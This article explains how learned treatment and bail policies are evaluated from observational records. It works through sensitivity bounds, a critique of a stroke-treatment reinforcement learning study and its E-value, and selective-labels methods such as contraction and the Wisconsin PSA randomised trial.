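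In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the two approaches produced about equally good policies. But giving the policy access to the disease subtype raised its value by 6.05 points (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), while access to a cognitive test score or any of four biomarkers made almost no difference. Correcting the bias from a missing variable does not give the policy the information in that variable.

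### Who sets the limit

Ordinary diagnostics cannot determine lambda or gamma, because they use only recorded variables. In the example hospital, doctors treated half of the patients, so overlap looks ideal. Every untreated patient has the same weight, so the effective sample size is the full 500. Importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation would also give the same wrong answer, 0.82.

A job-training trial that Jin and colleagues reanalysed shows the same problem in real data. The organisers decided at random who was eligible, but about 23% of the 9,223 applicants did not follow their assignment. Those who chose to train may have been more motivated or had fewer childcare or transport problems. The estimated probability of training, given education and past earnings, was between 0.27 and 0.73 for everyone, so checking overlap would not have revealed any problem.

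Someone therefore has to choose the limit, and Jin and colleagues leave that to policymakers. They suggest two ways to inform the choice. One is to leave out each recorded variable in turn, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume a hidden cause would have a similar influence. This is a useful reference point, but it can be badly misleading when the most important variable is missing. If the hospital had recorded only age, and age changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.5, the analyst would set λ at 1.5. The minimum survival for "never treat" would then be 0.775, and the analyst would recommend a policy with no benefit.

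The other way is to compare the results with those from an instrument, such as random eligibility in the job-training trial. Jin and colleagues chose the smallest λ at which their worst-case estimates were at least as cautious as the instrument's for 80% of applicants. This gave a λ of 2.5 for the cautious rule and 4.5 for the other. The method uses evidence about hidden causes, but the 80% threshold is itself a judgement, and most hospital records contain no such instrument.

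Developers who want their policy adopted have a reason to choose a low limit on how strong a hidden cause could be. Reporting the strength at which the conclusion fails, as Namkoong and colleagues do, makes such a choice harder to hide and lets readers apply their own judgement. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the original decisions what limit is plausible, and confirming high-stakes results in a limited live test.

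Percentages are easier to discuss with doctors than odds ratios. At the example hospital, the analyst could ask the doctors whether they treated any kind of patient, recognisable at the bedside but not from the chart, more than 70% of the time. If they treated 80% of severe patients, the correct answer would be yes.

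## A stroke treatment policy whose advantage vanished

Sensitivity analysis deals with causes left out of an analysis, but a policy's apparent advantage can also come from how an analyst handles recorded information. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, describes a stroke treatment policy that seemed to beat doctors and scored very well on a common sensitivity measure. The advantage disappeared when Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the reward. Rhee, who works for the Korean medical AI company JLK, attributes the apparent advantage to a form of confounding carried by the reward, but the study's results are better explained by errors in estimating the policy's value.

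### Two decisions and six treatments

The data come from a registry at 20 large Korean hospitals. It records ischaemic strokes, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. To prevent further strokes, doctors give antiplatelet drugs or anticoagulants, both of which make clots less likely, and often add a statin to lower cholesterol.

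The policy chooses a treatment for each patient twice, soon after admission and at discharge, from the same six options. At discharge, doctors gave 59% of patients two antiplatelet drugs, 16% an anticoagulant with a statin, and 15% an antiplatelet drug with a statin. The others received an anticoagulant alone, one antiplatelet drug alone, or none of these drugs.

The policy bases its choices on 421 features, but 414 of them are almost identical at both decisions. Six of the other seven only record treatments, and the seventh, a severity score after 24 hours, is missing for about 80% of patients. The two-decision problem is therefore close to a single-decision problem.

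Rhee tried five families of algorithms. Three (CQL, BCQ and IQL) look for better actions while discouraging choices that the records hardly cover. Decision Transformer predicts the actions that go with a given result, and behavioural cloning copies the doctors. In an initial comparison on a larger set of patients, none of the five showed an advantage over the doctors. Rhee then used one version of CQL to compare rewards, training and testing it 15 times for each reward on different splits of the data. Rhee estimated the values with fitted Q-evaluation, because importance weighting would have left an effective sample of only about 94 patients.

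### The advantage under different rewards

The rewards are based on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward at three months is

−mRS/6 − 0.3 × [patient died] + 0.1 × [mRS is 0 or 1],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. A smaller early reward depends on the change in severity over the first 24 hours, where the hospital recorded it.

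The prognosis-adjusted reward replaces the three-month reward with

−(mRS − f(x))/6,

where f(x) is the disability that a separate model predicts from the patient's features x, leaving out the treatments. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. Some versions of the reward also subtract 0.2 if the patient's condition clearly worsened within 72 hours, and the fully adjusted version reduces this penalty by the amount expected from the patient's features.

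| Three-month reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated advantage over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Prognosis-adjusted | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Standard | Ordinary | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Prognosis-adjusted | Ordinary | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis-adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

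With the standard reward, the policy appeared slightly better than the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding the penalty for early worsening strengthened the result to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Adjusting the three-month reward alone gave +0.0033 (p = 0.132), and adjusting both parts gave +0.0025 (p = 0.291), neither of which was distinguishable from zero. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even +0.0101 is only about 0.06 of a point.

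To find out which part of the reward was responsible, Rhee ran a factorial experiment, varying two factors in every combination. Switching to the adjusted three-month reward lowered the estimate by 0.0036 without the worsening penalty and by about 0.0167 with it. The average drop was 0.0101 (p = 0.001), and the difference between the two drops was also significant (p = 0.004). Rhee describes the second factor as ordinary versus adjusted worsening, but the reported averages match the first four rows of the table, where the second factor is whether the reward includes a worsening penalty.

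The one-year comparison covered 35,744 of the patients. The estimated advantage was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) before adjustment and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after it. This comparison is a useful check on the choice of follow-up time but not an independent replication, because the patients, hospitals and methods are largely the same.

Rhee calls the proposed cause reward-embedded confounding. Severity at admission affects both the treatment that doctors choose and the patient's later disability. The reward is calculated from that disability, so, Rhee argues, a good prognosis can look like a benefit of the policy in the evaluation.

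### An E-value of 18

The sensitivity measure that Rhee used is the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the minimum strength of association, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

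*Website and R Package for Computing E-Values* (Mathur, Ding and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a risk ratio of 1.33, which has an E-value of 2. A hidden cause that doubled the risk of the outcome and was twice as common among treated people could account for the whole association, but a weaker one could not. The risk ratio of 1.46 reported for the vasopressin policy is also an E-value.

Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the advantage of +0.0101. Rhee argues that this high value gave false reassurance, because an E-value concerns causes outside the analysis, whereas severity was recorded and entered the analysis through the reward. Rhee is right that an E-value cannot detect every fault. VanderWeele and Ding warn that it does not cover measurement error, selection bias or missing data.

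However, the figure of 18.37 is not credible. *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions*, a guide to E-value software, calculates an E-value of 20.95 for the link between smoking and lung cancer, where smokers had more than ten times the risk. An advantage of 0.06 of a point on a disability scale should have a far smaller E-value.

The high value results from the unusual way Rhee converted the advantage in policy value into a risk ratio. Rhee divided the advantage by its standard error and took the exponential. A standard error shrinks as the number of observations grows, so this E-value rises with the amount of data even if the advantage stays the same. Rhee reports that it would be 35.79 if five of the test results were treated as independent and 302.43 if all 15 were. According to VanderWeele and Ding, a larger sample should not be able to make an E-value arbitrarily large.

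Their own conversion for continuous outcomes is RR ≈ exp(0.91d), where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Disability at three months has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or about 0.28 on the reward's scale, so d is about 0.036, which gives a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. Even if the whole advantage came from a third of the patients, roughly the share for whom the policy and the doctors disagreed, the E-value would be only about 1.4. This calculation is rough because the conversion was designed for comparing two treatments, but it suggests that an ordinary E-value would have shown the result to be fragile.

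Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably produces E-values that are too high, and argues that lower E-values would only make the original results less robust. That is true, but it also undermines the claim that the policy passed a sensitivity check. Misplaced reassurance from E-values appears to be common. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers using them conclude that confounding threatens their results.

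### What subtracting a prognosis cannot change

Suppose R is a patient's total reward and c(x) is any quantity calculated only from features that were fixed before treatment. The value of a policy π after subtracting c(x) is

E_π[R − c(x)] = E_π[R] − E[c(x)].

The last term is the same for every policy, because no policy can change who arrives at the hospital. Subtracting c(x) therefore lowers the learned policy's value and the doctors' value by the same amount and leaves the true difference between them unchanged.

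*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for sequences of decisions. *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues, 2015) proves it for single treatment decisions, without restricting how the features, treatments and outcomes are related. The 2015 paper recommends subtracting a prediction because this removes variation unrelated to treatment and makes estimates from small samples more precise.

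Rhee mentions earlier results of this kind but says they do not apply when the reward itself encodes a confounding pathway. The algebra holds even then, however strongly severity affects treatment or disability, provided that c(x) depends only on features fixed before treatment.

The last two rows of the table test this directly. Their rewards differ only by 0.2 times the predicted chance of early worsening, so the true advantage should be the same in both. Yet the estimates are −0.0065 and +0.0025, and the first looks significantly worse than the doctors. The gap of 0.0090 is almost as large as the advantage that Rhee set out to explain. Rhee gives a p-value of 0.279 for this gap, but if the two intervals are correct, a paired test on the same 15 runs could not give a p-value above about 0.06.

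Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward, so the two rows may describe different policies. But subtracting a baseline prediction does not change which policies are best, so a different result would still reflect errors in training or evaluation.

The same reasoning applies to the one-year comparison. Rhee describes one reward as subtracting average disability and the other as subtracting predicted disability. If so, the fall from +0.0133 to −0.0004 must come from estimation error, including chance, and not from a real advantage that exists under only one of the rewards.

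The three-month comparison is less clear, because the adjusted reward also drops the penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. A policy could really do better under one reward than under the other. One fewer death per hundred patients would be worth 0.003 through the penalty alone, most of the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033. Rhee does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of subtracting prognosis. An evaluation using −mRS/6 without the penalty, bonus or prediction would have done so.

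### Whether to call it confounding

In the hospital where "never treat" falsely appears to raise survival by 12 percentage points, subtracting a prognosis helps if severity is on the charts but the analyst leaves it out of the evaluation. Subtracting each patient's expected survival, 0.9 for mild cases and 0.5 for severe ones, removes the whole false gain because the remainders average zero in both the treated and untreated groups. If the analyst already compares patients of equal severity, there is no false gain and the subtraction changes nothing.

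Something similar could have happened in the stroke study. The prediction used 743 features, while the evaluation used only 421. Many of the omitted features were probably unimportant, since Rhee removed those that were nearly constant or mostly missing. But the hospital was also omitted, and it could affect both prescribing and recovery. If these omissions caused the false advantage, that would be confounding, but ordinary value confounding from variables missing from the evaluation. The E-value would cover it too, because it applies to any confounder the analysis has not adjusted for.

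Alternatively, the evaluation may have had the right variables but not fully adjusted for them. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) introduced the term "regularization-induced confounding" for a related problem. Regularisation makes a model's estimates less extreme to avoid fitting noise, but it can also weaken the adjustment for severity, so the model attributes part of severity's effect to the treatment. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) warns that this bias can be extreme even when the records include every confounder. Subtracting a good prediction first leaves the model less to adjust for.

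Rhee's separate analysis of statins fits this explanation. It used one model to predict outcomes for the 40,571 patients who received a statin and another for the 4,403 who did not, then compared their predictions for the same patients. Subtracting f(x) should lower both predictions equally and leave the estimated effect unchanged, but the effect fell by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Rhee treats this as independent confirmation of confounding in the reward, but it more likely shows that the models adjusted incompletely for prognosis. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent estimates of the unadjusted effect. The figure of 0.0355 corresponds to 0.21 of a point on the disability scale, but another appendix reports less than 0.01 using the same type of model and the same patients.

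Chance may also have contributed to the original advantage. Adjustment narrowed the confidence intervals by about 37% in both the one-year comparison and the three-month comparison without the worsening penalty, as expected if it removed irrelevant variation. The adjusted estimates are therefore probably more reliable, whatever caused the advantage.

The direction of the supposed bias also needs an explanation. Intensive treatment of sicker patients usually looks harmful, as it did in the sepsis records. Rhee says the direction reverses in this study because the reward is correlated with severity, but that correlation exists in ordinary studies too. Confounding would favour the learned policy if the policy tended to choose treatments that doctors had given to patients with better prospects, but Rhee does not show that it did.

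It is therefore safer to call what the experiment found "estimation error." Some of that error may come from confounding, but comparing rewards cannot show how much.

### Real benefits that adjustment may remove

The model that predicts disability is trained on patients who received treatment, so its predictions can include some of the treatment's benefit, and subtracting them may remove part of a real effect. Rhee estimated that this removes no more than 27% of the effect, based on how well baseline features predict who receives a statin. In simulations with known effects, the loss was 24% to 26%. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the adjusted advantage only from +0.0033 to about +0.0045.

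By the same algebra, an evaluation that fully accounted for baseline features would show no loss, so the loss in the simulations is another sign of incomplete adjustment. The 27% limit also concerns a single choice, whether to give a statin, and may not apply to a policy with six options.

A more serious loss is possible if the 743 features include consequences of treatment. According to the paper's account of its data, Rhee began with 749 features and removed only the six treatment indicators to get the 743 used for prediction. It lists disability at discharge, length of stay and discharge destination among the features removed later, to leave the 421 used by the policy. If the prediction used disability at discharge, subtracting the prediction would remove any benefit of early treatment that had appeared by discharge, and the rule about baseline features would no longer apply. But the paper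 elsewhere describes the features as available at admission, so it is unclear which account is correct.

Rhee also examined recurrent strokes in 32,583 patients. After adjustment for recorded differences, neither statins, nor two antiplatelet drugs, nor anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat were associated with a significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic strokes (p-values from 0.12 to 0.23). Stroke recurrence is closer than general disability to what the drugs are meant to prevent. But the analysis compares treatments and does not assess the learned policy, which could help by choosing the right treatment for each patient even if no treatment is best on average.

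The death rate was 0.5 percentage points lower with two antiplatelet drugs (p = 0.019). Confounding could also explain this difference, but the difference is another reason to separately test the effect of dropping the penalty for death.

### How much the study supports

The study gives no good reason to believe that the learned policy would treat these patients better than their doctors did. Rhee designed 14 rewards, and with that many attempts a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence. The results of +0.0101 and +0.0133 would remain significant after a standard correction for 14 tests, but only if their p-values were reliable. The gap between two estimates that should have been equal suggests that the p-values were unreliable. The 15 test results are also not independent, because they come from repeated divisions of the same patients.

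This does not show that the doctors' choices were the best possible. About 90% of patients received a statin, and more than 80% of those with an irregular heartbeat received an anticoagulant, so the records contain little evidence about the alternatives. The hospitals were large Korean referral centres with similar guidelines, and a policy might improve more on doctors' choices where treatment varies more. The analysis also excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month result, whose strokes were more severe on average.

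The study also found that the algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, across about 450 training runs. Whatever explains the vanished advantage, this difference is a good reason not to judge a policy by the value estimates of the algorithm that produced it.

Prognosis adjustment is a useful test of the evaluation. An analyst can keep the policy fixed, subtract from each patient's outcome a prediction based only on information from before treatment, and estimate the advantage again. If the estimate changes by more than chance would explain, the evaluation is unreliable. Unrecorded severity could still be biasing an estimate that stays the same.

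## Bail algorithms and the defendants who were never released

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. The court finds out whether released defendants miss their hearings or commit new crimes, but it never learns what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This gap is larger than the one in hospital records, which usually show whether a patient lived, whichever treatment the doctors chose.

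Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict, and here past judges' decisions determined which labels exist. The missing labels cause value confounding when judges also act on information the records omit, such as a defendant's manner or a relative's promise to help.

```
              U  (what the judge sees in court)
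             / \
            v   v
            D   Y
     (release    (would miss court
      or jail)    if released)
             \ /
              v
              recorded label
     (Y if released, blank if jailed)
```

### An algorithm that looks safer than it is

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. For 700 of them, a relative comes to the hearing and promises to bring them back for trial. If released, 10% of these defendants would miss court, compared with 50% of the other 300. The judge sees the relatives, but nobody records that they came. The judge releases all 700 and 100 of the others.

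| | Released | Missed court | Jailed | Would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative present | 700 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| No relative | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| All | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |

No real dataset contains the last column. An algorithm trained on the 800 released defendants learns that people with this file miss court 15% of the time. Its developer would predict 150 missed appearances if the court released everyone, but the true number is 220. Releasing the last 200 people would add 100 missed appearances, not the predicted 30. As in the hospital example, testing on held-out records would not expose the error. Without further assumptions, the records show only that the total would be between 120 and 320.

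A policy that is stricter than past decisions is easier to assess than a more lenient one. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work with a company that made small loans. When an algorithm rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, the repayment record showed whether the algorithm was right, but when it accepted someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

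### Contraction step by step

Judges differ in leniency, and many courts assign cases by rota, so a lenient judge and a strict one may hear similar defendants. The lenient judge's records then contain outcomes for defendants like those the strict judge jails. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this natural experiment in a method called contraction.

Suppose that two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 miss court. To assess an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, an analyst would:

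1. Take the lenient judge's cases and leave the 100 jailed defendants in jail.
2. Rank the 900 released defendants by the algorithm's prediction of risk.
3. Count the riskiest 200 as jailed, which leaves 700 released.
4. Count how many of those 700 actually missed court, and divide by all 1,000 cases.

If 63 of them missed court, the failure rate is 6.3%, compared with 8.4% for the strict judge. The analyst does not have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 700 people. The procedure cannot assess a release rate above 90%, because it would need outcomes for people whom even the lenient judge jailed. It also needs a lenient judge who has heard many cases, or a group of such judges.

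The comparison assumes that the judges' caseloads are alike. If the lenient judge mostly handled minor charges, the algorithm would get credit for an easier set of defendants.

Contraction also assumes that judges rank defendants in the same order. It tests the lenient judge's 100 detentions followed by the algorithm's 200. If the assumption holds, the strict judge also jails the lenient judge's 100, and the comparison isolates the choice of the other 200. But if the lenient judge is better at identifying risky defendants, some of the algorithm's apparent advantage may come from those first 100 detentions.

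For the same reason, the result may not apply to the algorithm working alone. Suppose the algorithm would have released 40 of the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed, and jailed 40 others in their place, 6 of whom missed court. The number of missed appearances could then be anywhere from 57 to 97, so the algorithm might be better or worse than the strict judge.

Judges' rankings can differ a great deal. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three hypothetical judges who decide whether people were negligent. The strictest finds 59% of people liable but wrongly condemns only 20 careful people, while the most lenient finds 51% liable and wrongly condemns 180. Strict and lenient judges in such a court differ in skill as well as threshold, so comparing them by leniency alone would be misleading.

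### The New York estimates

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied these ideas to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them. The algorithm combined many decision trees to predict risk from the current charge, the criminal record and age. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers used missed appearances as their main outcome, which they call "crime" for short.

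To keep caseloads similar, the researchers compared judges who worked in the same place, at about the same time and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and its crime rate was 9.9% lower. According to the contraction analysis, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. If it had jailed 6.6 points more, crime would have fallen by 20.1%. Across all four comparisons with the most lenient group, the algorithm needed 48.2% as many extra detentions as the judges to achieve the same reductions.

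The study's best-known figures come from a separate simulation in which the algorithm decided every case. It could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are less reliable than the contraction results because, when the algorithm released someone a judge had jailed, the researchers estimated the missing outcome from released defendants with similar records. This is the step that fails in the example with the relatives. When the researchers repeated the simulation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, they found smaller gains.

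The detention figure is also slightly beyond the range that contraction can check. Reducing a detention rate of 26.4% by 41.9% leaves about 15%, so the algorithm would release about 85% of defendants, while the most lenient group of judges released about 83%.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. This result does not rely on estimated outcomes. Unless the judges had some other reason to release these defendants, it is good evidence that they misjudged the risk.

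### Aims that the outcome leaves out

Judges may have considered more than the risk of a missed hearing. A judge might release a single parent who is likely to miss a hearing, or jail someone who would attend every hearing but has threatened a former partner. An algorithm scored only on missed appearances will seem to beat this judge, even if the judge predicts those appearances perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. It differs from the effect of hidden information because recording everything the judge saw would not remove it.

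The researchers checked the aims they could measure. In simulation, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities in detention. These results answer the most obvious versions of the objection, but they do not cover the effects of detention on a defendant's job or children, which the data do not record. Whether those effects should count is partly a legal question, since some courts tell judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

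Private information may also help some judges but not others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. It finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An average over all judges would not show this difference.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

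Researchers cannot easily randomise who goes to jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that instead randomised what the judge saw. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. The PSA rates the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed rule turns these ratings into a recommendation.

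The recommendation is either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying a deposit. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, so cash bail does not always mean detention. A computer calculated the PSA for every case, but judges saw it only in randomly chosen cases. An earlier paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes the trial as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

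The 2025 analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those enrolled. The researchers call someone a false negative if they receive a signature bond and are then arrested for a new crime. A false positive is someone who receives cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe false positives directly, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how the PSA changes their number. In each half of the trial,

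share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond = true negatives + false positives.

The left side is the same in both halves, apart from chance, because the PSA went to a random selection of cases. So if showing the PSA raises the share of true negatives by one percentage point, it must lower the share of false positives by one point. One line of the published article has the wrong sign for this relation, but the article's theorem and the 2024 preprint give the correct sign.

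Counts from Imai (2025), a talk by one of the researchers, show how the calculation works for new crimes.

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

With the PSA, false negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points. True negatives rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. The total error rate fell by about 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. This rough calculation doesn't adjust for defendants' characteristics. The talk's counts also imply a new-crime rate of 28%, while the article gives 25%. But the result agrees with the published finding of no significant change in either kind of error.

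The judge paid some attention to the PSA. Agreement with its recommendations rose from 70% of cases to 76%, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The extra agreement apparently did not make the decisions more accurate, though the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

The design assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the PSA in one case does not influence the next. If the judge learned from the scores and applied the lesson to cases without them, the two halves would look more alike than they should. The definition of an error does not account for whether cash bail would have prevented anything. Of the 238 people who received cash bail from the judge alone, 53 were still linked to a new crime.

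### The algorithm alone

Judges made the final decision in every case in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how the PSA would have performed on its own. Among the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, there were 195 in which the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. The records show what those defendants did on a signature bond. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so we don't know what those defendants would have done on a signature bond.

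In each of the 89 cases, either the judge or the PSA was wrong. Using this half of the trial alone, the difference in their total error rates could therefore fall anywhere within a range about 19 percentage points wide (2 × 89/943). Combining both halves narrows the range, and D'Amour notes that the resulting bounds are tighter than those from Lakkaraju and colleagues' earlier approach, which uses only the most lenient decision-maker.

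The bounds are still narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would produce more false positives than the judge. Even in the best case for the PSA, where all 89 people would have committed no new crimes, it would produce no more false positives than the judge only if at least 106 of the other 195 people, or 54%, had committed new crimes. The rate among everyone who received a signature bond from the judge alone was 30%.

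Whether the PSA is worse overall depends on how much each kind of error matters. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better only if one unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as one new crime by someone on a signature bond. The preprint's thresholds are 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. With equal weights, the judge is clearly better only for violent crimes, and the other two comparisons are inconclusive. The article's summary, that replacing the judge with the algorithm gives worse performance, is stronger than these results support, although no weighting the researchers tried favoured the PSA.

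They also gave Llama 3, an open-source language model, the same facts about each defendant and asked it to decide. It was harsher than the judge and produced more false positives. Llama 3 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The New York study suggests that an algorithm can greatly improve on judges, while the Wisconsin trial found no benefit, but the two tested different things. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguishes how an algorithm compares with a judge from how its advice changes the judge's decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the comparison with judges, and the Wisconsin trial used randomisation to measure the effect of advice. An algorithm could rank defendants better than a judge and still have no effect if the judge ignores good advice or follows it in the wrong cases.

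The trial's bounds on the PSA alone are closer to the New York question, but they compare policies that differ in strictness. In the cases where the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. A stricter policy will usually have more false positives, even if it ranks defendants equally well. Contraction avoids this by comparing the algorithm and the judges at the same release rate. A PSA with a higher threshold for cash bail might have done better in Wisconsin. The algorithms also differ, since the PSA is a simple points score and the New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases.

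Dyevre reviewed the wider evidence and found that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Wisconsin results fit this pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases where showing the PSA would help most, and found it worth showing only when the risk scores were high. Even this selective use would reduce the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

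### Bounds and missing outcomes in 2026

Recent methods make fewer assumptions about defendants whom judges jailed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm could achieve. If judges may have used unrecorded information, the method gives a range for some measures of error. A single value requires overlap and no unmeasured confounder.

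An average error rate can hide a small group of very harmful mistakes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) therefore calculates bounds on the average loss among the worst cases and uses them to decide whether a risk limit is certain to hold. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much learning each one would narrow the bounds, relative to the cost of obtaining it.

Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies it to patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The study compares predictions with the outcome where it is certain and with experts' guesses where it is not. Experienced judges could make similar guesses about jailed defendants, but these might repeat the mistakes in the original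 decisions. A lender can check such guesses by approving a few applicants it would normally reject, but a court could do so only by releasing defendants whom a judge wanted to jail.
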